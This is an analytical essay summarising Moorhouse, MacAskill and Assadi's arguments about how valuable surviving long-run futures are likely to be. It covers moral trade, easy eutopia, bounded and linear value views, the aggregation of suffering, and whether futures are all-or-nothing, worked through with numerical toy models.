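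Trade can give a minority far more of what it wants than its share of resources would suggest. A multi-millionaire who wants every Roman coin with Julius Caesar's portrait can acquire most of them with a tiny fraction of the world's wealth, because other people want them less. Similarly, most people might be content with a wonderful society in the Milky Way, while a minority wants to create as much wellbeing as possible. The majority could then keep this galaxy and let the minority have all the others within reach, and each group would get nearly everything it wanted.

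Trade is harder when two groups want the same resources and neither ever has enough. Moorhouse and MacAskill guess that if one person in 100 is altruistic, altruists would make up about 10% of the people whose wants keep growing in proportion to resources. So suppose a group that values only bliss controls 10 of 100 star systems, and a group that values only wisdom controls the other 90. If each group keeps its own, the bliss group achieves 10% of what it could with all 100, and the wisdom group 90%.

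The two groups could instead create some societies whose members are both blissful and wise. Suppose a shared system is 80% as good for each group as one devoted entirely to that group's aim. If they share 50 systems and devote 50 to wisdom alone, the wisdom group gets 50 + (0.8 × 50) = 90, the same as before. The bliss group gets 0.8 × 50 = 40, four times as much as before. The wisdom group would want some of the gain, so 40 is the most the bliss group could expect. The table shows how this limit changes with the quality of the shared systems.

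| Value of a shared system to each group, relative to a dedicated one | Most the bliss group can achieve without making the wisdom group worse off |
|---|---|
| 50% | 10% |
| 60% | 15% |
| 80% | 40% |
| 90% | 90% |

If the bliss group is right about what matters, these percentages measure the value of the whole future. Without trade, the future is worth 0.1. Trade makes it mostly great only if a shared system is at least 83% as good as a dedicated one, and Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that such aims are usually that compatible. If each group has a very particular idea of the best use of resources, a mixture may be nearly worthless to both.

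Groups with similar concerns may even find it harder to trade. Two religious groups that care only about worship, but of different gods, have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist. The *better futures discussion thread with fin moorhouse* describes a similar difficulty between people who think a great future must be recognisably human in its values and people who think it must be radically different, perhaps with AI successors in charge. The two sides could divide the available territory peacefully, but if each saw little value in the other's societies, neither would gain much beyond its own share.

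### How a bargain could fail

Threats could reverse the gains from trade. Suppose the wisdom group does not mind suffering. It could threaten to fill a few of its systems with suffering unless the bliss group hands over its own 10 systems. If the bliss group gives in, it ends up with nothing. If it refuses and the wisdom group carries out the threat, those few systems contain suffering, which is worse than leaving them empty. People with the right moral view may also be less willing to make threats of their own, which puts them at a disadvantage.

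MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a future in which carrying out threats uses 1% of all resources. If everyone uses the other 99% perfectly, and good and bad things weigh equally, the future is worth 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. If bad things weigh 100 times as much, it is worth 0.99 − 1 = −0.01, which is worse than extinction. At that weighting, if a future is worth 0.4 after trade, threats that used 0.4% of resources would cancel all its value. Courts already punish threats of violence, but it is hard to write a law that rules out every threat that could destroy value, and some groups might not agree to one.

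Laws can also block trade. If decisions are made by majority vote, the wisdom group could ban societies devoted to bliss, and the value of the future by the bliss group's standard would fall from 0.1 to zero. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this with how most rich countries ban psychedelic drugs, which only a minority values highly.

The timing of a bargain matters too, because many people today might accept a deal that guaranteed them long and comfortable lives. Once they were rich enough to have those anyway, they would bargain over wants that have no limit. Greater wealth is supposed to make people more generous, but it could also make them harder to satisfy.

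If power is concentrated, there may be nobody in power with the right view for others to trade with. Suppose one person in 1,000 would come to hold that view. If 10,000 people chosen at random share power, at least one of them will almost certainly come to hold it. If only ten people share power, the chance is about 1%, and for a single dictator it is 0.1%.

Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that the prospects for a mostly-great future depend heavily on which moral view is correct. Such a future seems likely if there is an upper limit on how good a future can be, good things can make up for bad ones, and bad things do not weigh much more heavily than good ones. If value grows in proportion to resources, they are uncertain, and pessimistic unless the correct view happens to fit well with its rivals. If bad things weigh very heavily, a mostly-great future is unlikely unless people can prevent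 threats. They recommend working hard to prevent threats, even if that means giving up a lot, and giving a small share of resources to views that are easy to satisfy.

They think that widespread agreement on the right view is unlikely, and that partial agreement followed by trade is more promising but faces serious obstacles. Still, the possibility of trade is a good reason to doubt that a surviving future is almost certain to be worth close to nothing. MacAskill now expects such a future to achieve 5–10% of the best feasible value, up from less than 1% before he considered these arguments.

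A defender of Bostrom could reply with an argument that Moorhouse and MacAskill make themselves. They compare a world in which almost no minds converge with one in which a large share of humans, aliens and AIs do. They find it less plausible that humans would converge only with one another, because human nature is such a weak guide. If almost no minds converge, nobody can do much good by their own standards. Someone with a billionth of all power might, by seeking more of it, raise the value of the future from a hundred-millionth to a millionth of what they could achieve with total control. If many minds converge, and a surviving future is worth 0.1, reducing the risk of extinction by one part in 100,000 does about as much good. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that a person who devoted their life to reducing the risk could reduce it by more than that, and that we should therefore base our decisions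 mostly on the possibility that many minds converge.

The defender can add that this is the kind of world Bostrom described. If most of what we can achieve depends on convergence, we should plan as though it will happen, and the main task may be to survive until it does. This is a good reason not to dismiss his suggestion merely because convergence is improbable. But it supports Maxipok only if convergence would bring surviving societies close to 0.9. Moorhouse and MacAskill use 0.1 to illustrate a world where many minds converge. At that level, most of the possible value would still be missing even if survival were certain.

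## How hard is a near-best future to reach?

*How hard to achieve is eutopia*, a short summary of Moorhouse and MacAskill's *No Easy Eutopia*, describes the "easy eutopia" view, on which almost any rich and free society would be close to the best possible. If this view is true, people don't have to agree on what is best or bargain their way towards it. Dichotomy then looks much more plausible, because most surviving civilisations will reach the high-value cluster without anyone steering them.

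### Abundance and freedom

Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a society, which they call common-sense utopia, that makes the view attractive. A hundred billion people are alive at any time, on Earth or elsewhere. All of them are wonderfully happy, can choose among many cultures, and are free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. Science advances without endangering anyone, bargaining has replaced war, nature has recovered, and animals and artificial minds suffer very little.

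For someone who mainly wants people to be able to live as they choose, this future is at least mostly great. On this view, wealth and individual freedom are nearly enough, and people might achieve both without aiming at an ideal. The faults of the present world don't refute this view. A person with chronic pain and an otherwise excellent life may be far from their ideal life today but very close to it once a cure exists.

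The 0-to-1 scale makes the judgement more exact. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi say that, by their own common-sense intuitions, no future is so good that a 0.1% chance of it, with extinction otherwise, would be better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Most people would probably agree, but this shows only that common-sense utopia is worth more than 0.001. It would have to match a 50% chance of the best feasible future to count as mostly great, and a 90% chance to count as near-best. Many people would still prefer the certainty at those odds, though some may prefer it because they think it is wrong to gamble with everyone's lives, rather than because they think it is the better prospect.

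### Catastrophes that went unnoticed

Moorhouse and MacAskill's first argument against easy eutopia is historical. Since the beginning of farming, most people have lived in societies with some combination of slavery, the subjugation of women, brutal punishment and rigid inherited rank. Often the wrong wasn't obvious even to the victims. Moorhouse and MacAskill call such conditions moral catastrophes, meaning large losses of value, whether or not many people are to blame. They attribute these catastrophes to the moral beliefs of the time rather than a lack of resources, so greater wealth alone might not have ended them.

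They think we are living through another catastrophe. Farming causes intense suffering to tens of billions of animals a year, which may outweigh most or all of the gains in human wellbeing over the last few centuries. People with other outlooks see other catastrophes. Opponents of abortion see one in the more than 70 million abortions a year, over 100 times the number of homicides. Many religious believers think most of humanity follows the wrong faith or none. Socialists see extreme inequality and workers alienated from what they make.

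The people making these complaints can't all be right, so the number of complaints is weak evidence that the present world fails by the correct standard. The history of slavery is better evidence, because nearly everyone now agrees that slavery was wrong. But a defender of easy eutopia can answer that people in a common-sense utopia live as they choose, which slaves could not do. The main threat to the defender's view is then moral errors that leave everyone content.

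### One error in an excellent world

Moorhouse and MacAskill give a long list of such errors. The simplest concerns the number of people. Suppose a civilisation could support either 100 billion people with a wellbeing of 100 each or 100 trillion with a wellbeing of 1 each. Everyone in either population would be glad to be alive, so nobody would have a reason to complain. On the total view, which adds up everyone's wellbeing, the smaller population is a tenth as good as the larger one. On a critical-level view, only wellbeing above some positive level counts in a population's favour, and any shortfall below that level counts against it. If the level is 2, the smaller population is worth 9.8 trillion and the larger one −100 trillion, which is far worse than extinction.

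Minds that run on computers raise a similar problem, since they could come to outnumber biological ones. If people own digital beings as they now own software, those beings might be much worse off than they could have been, even if they are content. Ownership might also be wrong in itself, or each shutdown might count as a death. But if digital beings have full rights, including votes, and multiply quickly, they would soon control most of society. Almost everything of value could then be lost if human values are distinctively important.

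Some philosophers think pleasure makes a life good, and others think satisfied desire does. On a third view, the objective list view, knowledge, friendship and the appreciation of beauty also count in themselves. If this view is right, a universe of "happiness machines", which feel constant bliss but never grow or direct their own lives, might lack nearly everything worthwhile. But if only experience matters, a universe of friendship, art and achievement might waste resources that could have supported far more bliss.

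The first wave of space settlers might claim nearly all the resources that will ever be available. If these go to whoever arrives first, a few people may end up with most of them, but if everyone alive gets an equal share, much may go to people who squander it. On some environmentalist and suffering-focused views, it is best to leave most of space alone, but people who think flourishing lives are better than barren rock would consider that an enormous waste.

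A society could also care too little about its own future. If it values each year 2% less than the year before, it would accept one extra unit of value next year in exchange for losing one unit every year starting 300 years from now. It would count that loss as about 0.12 of a unit, even if it lasted a million years.

Each of these is an error only if some particular moral view is correct. An easygoing liberal can deny that a small population is a mistake, or that it matters which theory of wellbeing guides a society whose members are all satisfied. But to reject the whole list, they must hold that the number of people, the kinds of minds and the sources of their happiness all make little difference once everyone has what they want. Few people have thought about all these questions carefully enough to be confident of that.

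### Value as a product

Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that one flaw could greatly reduce the value of a future because that value is the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity. If a future scores 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 on six factors, the average is 0.78 but the product is only 0.02.

In the simplest model, each factor is independent and equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. A single factor then has a 50% chance of reaching 0.5. With two factors, if the first is x, the product reaches 0.5 only if the second is at least 0.5/x, which has probability 1 − 0.5/x. Integrating this over x from 0.5 to 1 gives 0.5 − 0.5 ln 2, or about 15%.

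| Number of factors | Chance that the product reaches 0.5 | Average product |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.5 |
| 2 | 15% | 0.25 |
| 3 | 3% | 0.125 |
| 5 | 0.07% | 0.03 |

The chances need a small correction, because a value of 1 on the scale is the 99.99th percentile of likely futures rather than a perfect score on every factor. With five factors, the product at that percentile is about 0.64. A mostly-great future then needs a product of only half of that, 0.32, which has a probability of about 0.6%. The average future is worth about 0.05 on the scale.

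The same model counts against Dichotomy. With five factors, about 86% of futures are worth less than 0.1 on the corrected scale, 14% are worth between 0.1 and 0.9, and only 0.03% are worth more, so futures cluster near zero with no second cluster at the top. The 14% in the middle account for nearly two-thirds of the expected value, so it would matter a great deal which of those futures we got.

Multiplication is clearly right for some factors. On the total view, a population's value is the number of people multiplied by their average wellbeing, so if either is zero, the value is zero. Multiplying by diversity is harder to justify. A world of happy, free people who were all identical would have no value, because its diversity would be zero, although many people would think it worth something. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a flawed future to a life that is excellent except for severe depression,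 which may be closer to a typical life than to the best ones. But a typical life is still worth a lot. If no factor could fall below 0.5, the average product of five would be 0.24 instead of 0.03.

Adding the factors gives a very different result. If a future's value is the average of its five scores, it has a 50% chance of reaching 0.5, and this holds for any number of factors. Its chance of reaching 0.9 is only 1 in 3,840. Mostly-great futures are then common, near-best ones are still rare, and most futures fall between the extremes, as on the gradual view.

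The factors may also be correlated, since a society that reasons well about one moral question may reason well about others. In the extreme case where all five factors always have the same value, their product reaches 0.5 whenever that value is at least 0.87, which happens 13% of the time, compared with 0.07% if the factors are independent. But some factors might be negatively correlated. A civilisation that copied its happiest people as often as possible would do better on happiness and worse on diversity. Nobody knows how many factors there are, how they combine or how strongly they are correlated, so the model shows only how a near-best future could be rare.

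Moorhouse and MacAskill also offer a psychological reason why such futures seem closer than they are. People often think their lives would be nearly ideal if they had one more thing, then get it and find that much is still missing. Judgements about society may shift in the same way. But the later judgement isn't necessarily more accurate, since someone who gets used to a wonderful life and stops appreciating it may have been right at first to think it nearly ideal.

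### Fussy and easygoing views

A more systematic approach is to ask how common mostly-great futures are on each moral view. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider the likely surviving futures in which people pursue whatever is best no harder than they do today. They call a view fussy if mostly-great futures are very unlikely among these, with a probability of perhaps less than 1%, and easygoing to the extent that they are likely. (Whether people would try harder is the separate question of convergence.)

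On the simplest unbounded views, value grows in proportion to resources, so even an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve just one 20-billionth or so of the possible value. These linear views are fussy because a mostly-great future requires people to have most of the accessible resources and also to use them well, which is much harder if the best uses are far better than the rest. Moorhouse and MacAskill set aside views on which value grows faster than resources, because such views are even fussier and seem very implausible to them. They also set aside views on which value grows more slowly than resources but without limit, because they think these share most of the problems of the alternatives.

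The *better futures discussion thread with fin moorhouse* points out that even a future worth 0.00001 does not have to be barren or hollow. Our own world with all the harm and pain removed might be worth no more than that.

Still, linear views have a consequence that many people cannot accept. On these views, a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, would be vastly better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia, because that utopia is limited to one solar system out of about 10²² within reach. This is one reason to think value has a ceiling.

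### A ceiling on value

*Beyond Existential Risk* uses bounded total utilitarianism as its main example of a view with a ceiling. The value of a future is

V = f(w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ),

where each w is one individual's wellbeing and f always increases but never passes a fixed limit. To see how this works, measure total wellbeing W in common-sense utopias and let f(W) = W/(W + 0.25), which has a limit of 1.

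| Total wellbeing, in common-sense utopias | Value |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 0.998 |

Common-sense utopia is worth 0.8 here, and a civilisation 10²² times as large can add at most 0.2. If most surviving civilisations do at least as well as common-sense utopia, their futures are worth between 0.8 and 1, while extinction is worth 0. A low ceiling would therefore produce the upper cluster that Dichotomy requires, even if values did not converge. It would also avoid the conclusion that we should accept almost any sacrifice for a tiny chance of an enormous gain, because no gain could be large enough to justify it.

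MacAskill and Assadi observe that the ceiling has to fall within a fairly narrow range, low enough for most surviving civilisations to get close to it but high enough that the world is not close to it already. If the world were already close, there would be little left to gain from protecting the long-run future.

A higher ceiling could also produce two clusters. Suppose it takes 10¹¹ star systems, roughly a galaxy's worth, to reach a value of 0.8, and each tenfold step in size from one system to 10²² is equally likely. About 43% of futures are then worth less than 0.1, 48% are worth more than 0.9, and 9% are in between. This distribution is all-or-nothing, but its bottom cluster includes a happy civilisation of a billion star systems, a kind of failure that few people who worry about existential catastrophe have in mind.

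If the value of the whole universe has a ceiling, present decisions also depend on distant populations. To know how much good a new hospital would do, we would have to know how well the ancient Egyptians lived and whether aliens are thriving in other galaxies, since both affect how close the universe is to the ceiling. MacAskill and Assadi find this absurd, but it follows from any view on which the value of one part of the universe depends on what exists elsewhere.

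If aliens are numerous, a bounded view may also be nearly linear in practice. A short stretch of a smooth curve is almost straight, and everything humanity could add may cover only a short stretch of the value curve. With the formula above and nobody else in the universe, two common-sense utopias are worth only 11% more than one. If the universe already contains the wellbeing of 1,000 common-sense utopias, adding two does 99.8% more good than adding one. The ceiling then barely makes a near-best future for humanity easier to reach.

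That result depends on the shape of the curve. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives the hyperbolic tangent (tanh) as an example of a bounded function. Far along that curve, each added unit closes about 86% of the remaining gap to the upper bound. Other populations make everything we add less valuable, but our second unit is still worth only about 14% as much as our first. The near-linear result holds if everything humanity could add is small compared with the scale on which the curve bends, but it doesn't follow from the size of the universe alone.

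Applying the ceiling only to the difference humanity makes removes the dependence on aliens but causes another problem. Imagine that a coin toss has decided whether distant aliens have 10 units of wellbeing or none. One project would add 10 units either way, so the universe would contain 20 or 10. Another would add 1 unit if the aliens have 10 and 20 units if they have none, so the universe would contain 11 or 20. Both projects give the universe a 50% chance of 20 units, but otherwise the second leaves it with 11 rather than 10. Yet when the formula above is applied to humanity's difference, the first project is worth 0.98 on average and the second 0.89, so the first counts as better. Moorhouse and MacAskill treat results like this as a major problem for such views.

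### Combining goods and bads

Even a view with a low ceiling may be fussy because of how it treats suffering. Under separate aggregation, we add up all the goods and apply the ceiling, do the same for all the bads, and subtract the second result from the first. Under joint aggregation, we subtract the bads from the goods first, then apply the ceiling once. The table compares the two methods, using the earlier formula for both goods and bads. One unit of good is one common-sense utopia, and one unit of bad is equally large in the other direction.

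| Future | Separate | Joint |
|---|---|---|
| 5 units of good, no bad | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 10 units of good, 1 of bad | 0.18 | 0.97 |
| 10²² units of good, 1 of bad | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| 1,000,001 units of good, 1,000,000 of bad | 0.00 | 0.80 |

If goods and bads are aggregated separately, a single bad star system among 10²² good ones reduces the value of the future from 1 to 0.2. One part in 10²² of the world's present wealth, which Moorhouse and MacAskill put at $400 trillion, would be about four millionths of a cent. On these views, a mostly-great future must therefore contain almost nothing bad, which makes the views fussy even though they set a low upper limit on value.

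Joint aggregation is far less demanding, but it also produces a strange result. In the last row, a million units of bad cancel a million units of good, so adding one more common-sense utopia raises the value of the whole universe from that of extinction to 0.8. Moorhouse and MacAskill find it implausible that so small a change could matter so much.

They conclude that a view is likely to be easygoing only if it places a low ceiling on value, applies that ceiling to the difference humanity makes, and counts goods and bads together rather than separately. They consider such views a narrow and rather implausible group, so easy eutopia is probably false.

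The conclusion is weaker than the classification suggests, because every position in it has implications that are hard to believe. On a linear view, a 0.001% chance of a near-best future is better than common-sense utopia for certain. On separate aggregation, a 50-50 gamble between extinction and a universe of flourishing is better than the certainty of that same universe with one bad star system in it. Someone who is very confident that common-sense utopia is close to ideal could reasonably accept the oddities of joint aggregation instead. The classification also covers only views that can rank every pair of prospects and satisfy the other axioms of expected utility. It therefore leaves out the view, which many people may hold, that a small paradise and a galaxy of strange but happy minds can't be compared.

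### If badness has no floor

The formula in the table puts the same limit on badness as on goodness. MacAskill and Assadi argue that badness has no limit. They imagine an "infernotopia" in which all the solar system's resources support a huge number of beings living very long lives of excruciating suffering. Someone could build a machine that might painlessly end civilisation before the infernotopia began, but would otherwise make it ten times as large.

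If a hell ten times as large is ten times as bad, they should use the machine only if it has more than a 90% chance of working. If the first hell is already close to the worst possible, enlarging it makes things only slightly worse, and they should use the machine even if it will almost certainly fail. That seems wrong, because however bad a world is, it seems possible to make it twice as bad by making it much larger.

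If this is combined with a low upper limit on how good a future can be, survival looks dangerous. If common-sense utopia is close to the best possible future, then a future that filled all 10²² accessible systems with suffering would be roughly 10²² times as bad as the best future is good. Survival would have negative expected value if the chance of such a future were more than about one in 10²². At a chance of one in a trillion, the expected harm would be about ten billion times the value of common-sense utopia.

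The result undermines the case for Maxipok that a low ceiling was supposed to provide. It would make human extinction better in expectation than survival, unless aliens would then settle our part of space and be more likely than humans to fill it with suffering, as Moorhouse and MacAskill note. Futures also would not fall into two clusters, since they could be bad to any degree.

Most people will take this as a reason to reject the combination. They could drop the ceiling on goodness, but linear views are fussy. Or they could put a limit on badness and accept the strange conclusion about the machine. A milder difference between good and bad has much less extreme effects. MacAskill tentatively estimates that, allowing for uncertainty about morality, suffering deserves four to ten times as much weight as happiness. At ten times, and with no limit on either, a future is worth having if it contains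 more than ten times as much happiness as suffering.

One reader of the 2026 paper replied that futures full of suffering are very unlikely. The reader argued that if a life is worse than nothing when the person living it would prefer to die, and future beings can end their lives, few will go on living such lives. The reader made an exception for suffering that someone creates deliberately as a threat.

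This reply depends on what makes a life bad. If a bad life means one that its owner would rather end, the reply is nearly true by definition for beings free to act on that preference. But people in severe pain often want to live, out of hope, fear or concern for others. If suffering makes a life bad whatever the sufferer wants, these people may be living bad lives by choice. Anyone who designed digital workers would also have a reason to make them want to keep living, however they felt.

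The tens of billions of animals on farms each year cannot choose to leave, and neither could a digital mind whose owner controlled when it ran. Lives could also be numerous and so short that most of the suffering was over before anyone could object. Even if the reply justified treating a future full of suffering as a million times less likely, the remaining chance could still be far above one in 10²², which is too high for someone who thinks goodness has a low upper limit and badness has no limit.

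The reply is stronger if suffering has only ten times the weight of happiness. If a future would otherwise contain equal amounts of both, and its inhabitants could avoid 95% of the suffering, its net value would rise from −9 to 0.5, measured in units of the happiness it contains. But they could avoid it only if they had the power to refuse or escape a bad existence, and surviving societies could differ greatly in how many beings they gave that power to.

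## If the best uses of resources are far better than the rest

Futures could be all-or-nothing even if surviving societies never converge and value has no ceiling. The third argument for Dichotomy in *Beyond Existential Risk* is that one use of matter and energy might do vastly more good per unit than almost anything else people are likely to do with them. If so, a civilisation that devoted all its resources to that use would have an enormously good future, and the future of one that devoted them all to other things would be worth close to 0 by comparison, however large and happy it was.

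MacAskill and Assadi call the premise of this argument the "extremity of the best". They use "valorium" as a placeholder for whatever the best use turns out to be. If pleasure is all that matters, valorium might be the kind of computer that produces the most pleasure per joule. The argument works best if value grows in proportion to resources, because if value had a low ceiling, a civilisation could make up for using resources inefficiently by using more of them.

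### The thousandfold threshold

MacAskill and Assadi define the premise in terms of the uses of resources that are likely if humanity survives the near term. A use's efficiency is the value it produces per unit of resources. The best uses are those at least 90% as efficient as the 99.9th percentile, and the ordinary good uses are all others with positive value. The premise is true if the ordinary good uses are, on average, less than a thousandth as efficient as the best uses.

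This claim is demanding because a few fairly good uses can lift the average over the threshold. Suppose one use in 100 is close to the best, another one in 100 is a fifth as efficient as the best, and the rest do almost no good. Ordinary good uses then average about 0.2% of the best, which is twice the threshold. The premise holds only if very few uses fall between the best and the negligible.

Almost every possible arrangement of matter is worthless, so the best arrangement is far better than almost all the possible ones. It is easy to conclude from this that the best arrangement is also far better than almost all the likely ones, but that doesn't follow. Most ways of arranging matter don't make a working car, yet car companies still make working cars. Similarly, a galaxy of ordinary happy lives may be far from the best use of a galaxy, but it is nothing like a random arrangement of atoms.

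In their earlier work, Moorhouse and MacAskill thought the distribution of efficiency was probably heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are much more common than on a bell curve. They noted that wealth, city sizes and citations of scientific papers follow this pattern. But they were arguing that mostly-great futures are hard to reach, which requires only that few uses are even half as efficient as the best. If ordinary good uses are a tenth as efficient as the best, mostly-great futures may be rare, but a typical surviving future is still worth about 0.1 rather than nothing, which does not support Dichotomy.

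A heavy tail doesn't establish the thousandfold gap either. If efficiency is lognormally distributed, meaning its logarithm follows a bell curve, and the best use is a one-in-a-million result, then the best uses are about 70 times as efficient as the mean when the bell curve's standard deviation is 1, and about 2,000 times when it is 2. Nobody knows which figure is closer, and the real distribution can't be exactly lognormal, because some uses do harm and physics limits how much a joule can achieve. MacAskill and Assadi also expect extra probability at both ends, since some future people will try to do as much good as possible and a much smaller number will try to do as much harm as possible.

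### How much better can an experience be?

Most of the evidence is about pleasure and pain. Some people describe moments that seem worth more than years of ordinary life. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. Dostoevsky said that a person could give up ten years of life for a few seconds of the bliss he felt with his epilepsy. Taken literally, that makes each second of bliss tens of millions of times as good as a second of normal life. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect both men were exaggerating and doubt that either would have chosen to die a decade earlier.

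Gómez-Emilsson and Percy (2023), in *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis*, tried to measure such differences. In 2019 they paid people $1.75 each on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to recall the most and second most pleasurable experiences of their lives, and the most and second most painful. Respondents rated these experiences from 0 to 10, then estimated how many times as intense each top experience was as its runner-up. Of 110 responses, 13 seemed to come from bots or people who weren't trying. Excluding these left 97 responses, and excluding unclear and inconsistent answers left 77 for each of the main questions.

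The median answer was 2, for both pleasure and pain. The researchers hypothesize that the most intense human experiences are at least 100 times as intense as the mildest, whereas a 0-to-10 scale suggests a factor of ten at most. They reasoned that if the top experience is twice as intense as the next, only about six steps of that size would cover a factor of 100.

But the gaps usually shrink further down a ranking. If intensities follow a Pareto distribution, a standard heavy-tailed distribution, and the first experience is typically twice as intense as the second, the second is typically only 1.4 times as intense as the third, and the tenth 1.07 times as intense as the eleventh. It would take nearly 60 experiences, not seven, to get down to a hundredth of the top one's intensity. Most adults have had far more than 60, so a hundredfold range is still quite possible, but the ratio between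 the top two is weak evidence for it.

What people mean by calling one experience twice as intense as another is also unclear. More than 85% of respondents gave a larger ratio than their own ratings implied, for example by rating two experiences 10 and 8 but calling the first twice as intense. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy suggest that people squeeze their most extreme experiences into the top of the scale. An equally simple explanation is that "twice as intense" is a figure of speech. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy also found that the answers fitted simulations better when experiences followed a lognormal distribution than when they followed a bell curve. However, they first rescaled all the results to run from 0 to 1, so the comparison tests the shape of the distribution and not the size of the ratios.

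Research on perception gives some evidence against heavy tails. Under a Weber–Fechner law, felt intensity rises with the logarithm of the stimulus, so going from 50 lamps to 100 feels like about the same increase as going from one lamp to two. Our perception of light, sound and weight roughly follows such laws, and *Beyond Existential Risk* reports some indication that pleasant feelings do too. If so, adding more of whatever causes pleasure soon increases pleasure very little.

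These laws apply within one kind of experience but may not apply between kinds. Holding newborn twins may be less than twice as good as holding one newborn, but either could be many orders of magnitude better than eating ice cream. The man who created a well-known index of insect stings from his own experience said that ten honey bee stings equal one harvester ant sting, and ten of those equal one bullet ant sting. That is a hundredfold range within stings alone, though it is one man's judgement.

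People's choices also provide evidence. In informal polls by MacAskill and Assadi, people generally refused to accept a 50% chance of death in exchange for an indefinitely long life of the best possible experiences, but they may have refused only because they didn't want to die. Two other choices avoid that problem. In both, the safe option is ten years as good as the best moments of your life so far.

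- In the first, the alternative is a 0.1% chance of ten years of the best possible experience, and otherwise ten years that are neither good nor bad.
- In the second, the alternative is three days of the best possible experience, followed by neutral experience for the rest of the ten years.

Ten years is about 1,200 times as long as three days. So anyone who cares only about the total amount of good experience and takes the safe option must think the best possible experience is less than about 1,000 times as good as the best they have had. MacAskill and Assadi find the safe option better, or at least not clearly worse, but admit that this judgment may only show a lack of imagination.

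The choices also compare the best possible experience with the best moments of a human life, whereas the premise compares the best uses of resources with ordinary good ones. Someone might think that the best possible experience is 100 times as good as their own best moments, and that those are 20 times as good as an ordinary pleasant hour. They would take the safe option both times, even though they think the best is 2,000 times as good as the ordinary.

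### Minds that nobody has met

All of this evidence comes from human beings, who did not evolve to be happy. An animal can lose all its chances of having offspring within a few minutes, but it can't gain nearly as much in that time. MacAskill and Assadi think this explains why terrible pain is so much easier to cause than rapturous joy. Minds with a different origin might feel joy at least as intense as our worst pain. Intense feelings may also use energy, in which case evolution would have favoured feelings no stronger than necessary. Someone designing a mind for its own happiness would have no such reason to limit its joy. Human limits are therefore a poor guide to the limits of other minds, though this doesn't show that those limits are a thousand times higher.

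Efficiency depends not only on intensity but also on how many minds a given amount of energy can support, which no survey of human feelings can measure. By Bostrom's estimates, one star could support ten billion people or enough computation for 10²⁵ minds like ours. If those minds were exactly as happy as people, the computers would be 10¹⁵ times as efficient without any experience being more intense. The best uses would then be far better than the rest if most other likely uses involved biological people. But if nearly every advanced civilisation ran on computers, ordinary uses would have the same advantage and the gap might disappear.

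The premise is even harder to assess if wellbeing consists of something other than pleasure. Suppose it consists of satisfied desires, and someone creates a being that wants a wonderful life vastly more than we want ours. If the being gets that life, it is unclear whether it is vastly more satisfied than we are or just needs more to be equally satisfied. If beauty matters in itself, there is no obvious way to tell whether the deepest possible appreciation of it is worth a thousand times as much as enjoying a sunset. MacAskill and Assadi are agnostic about the premise. That seems right, since the human evidence is ambiguous and the rest of the question has hardly been studied.

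### If different groups hold the resources

Even a thousandfold gap leads to Dichotomy only if nearly all resources go to the best use or nearly all go to other uses. Different groups might settle different parts of space and use them according to different values. If groups that pursue the best use hold 30% of all resources, the future is worth about 0.3, because the ordinary uses of the other 70% add less than 0.001. The larger the gap, the more closely the value of the future matches the share of resources that goes to the best use, and that share could be anything from none to all. Individuals might also split their own resources between the best use, selfish uses and mistaken ideals. Forethought doubts that trade would change these outcomes much when each group has such a specific aim.

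MacAskill and Assadi conclude that giving better moral views slightly more influence when space settlement begins could slightly raise the value of the whole future. Maxipok would ignore a gain of one percentage point because the change is not drastic. The argument for this gain requires that resources actually be divided among groups with different aims. If one ruler with one aim took everything, the future would be worth about 1 or about 0, and the same might happen later if one group conquered the rest.

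One reader of the paper argued online that division could support Dichotomy instead. With a vast number of groups, their differences would average out, and nearly every surviving future would have about the same total value. The main task would then be to survive until the division. Simple arithmetic supports the claim about averaging. Suppose all groups have equal resources, and each independently has a 30% chance of pursuing the best use.

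| Number of groups | Expected value of the future | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.3 | 0.14 |
| 1,000 | 0.3 | 0.014 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.3 | 0.0005 |

With a million groups, futures fall into two narrow clusters, at 0 and 0.3, but people could still change the value of the upper one. If better arguments or fairer rules before the division raised each group's chance from 30% to 31%, the total across a million groups would almost certainly be close to 0.31. Dichotomy fails here because it requires the clusters to stay where they are whatever we do.

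The groups are also unlikely to be independent, because they would share a history and perhaps a few widely used AI advisers. If the correlation between any two groups' choices were only 0.1, the total for a million groups would be as uncertain as the total for ten independent ones. The groups are unlikely to have equal resources either, and if one group held half, its choice alone would move the total by 0.5.

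The objection is right only about timing. Once a million groups have separated, persuading one of them changes the total by only a millionth, so anyone who wants to affect the total needs to act on what the groups have in common, probably before they separate. The influence might not last long enough, but the reader's argument gives no reason to think lasting influence is impossible.

### Averaging over what nobody knows

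The second general argument against Dichotomy is that nobody can be sure about convergence, ceilings or how much better the best uses of resources are than the rest. Someone unsure whether futures are all-or-nothing or spread out should average the two possibilities, and the average includes futures of middling value. The table combines a sharply divided distribution, in which only 2% of futures are worth between 0.1 and 0.9, with one in which every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Percentages are rounded.

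| Confidence in the divided distribution | Below 0.1 | From 0.1 to 0.9 | Above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 49% | 2% | 49% |
| 90% | 45% | 10% | 45% |
| 80% | 41% | 18% | 41% |
| 50% | 29% | 41% | 29% |

Even someone who is 80% confident in the divided distribution should give almost a fifth of their probability to the middle. Their overall distribution still has two peaks, but a very strong form of Dichotomy needs very strong evidence. If a project to improve quality would help only when values are spread out, someone who is 90% confident in the divided distribution should count it at roughly a tenth of its full worth, which may still be a lot.

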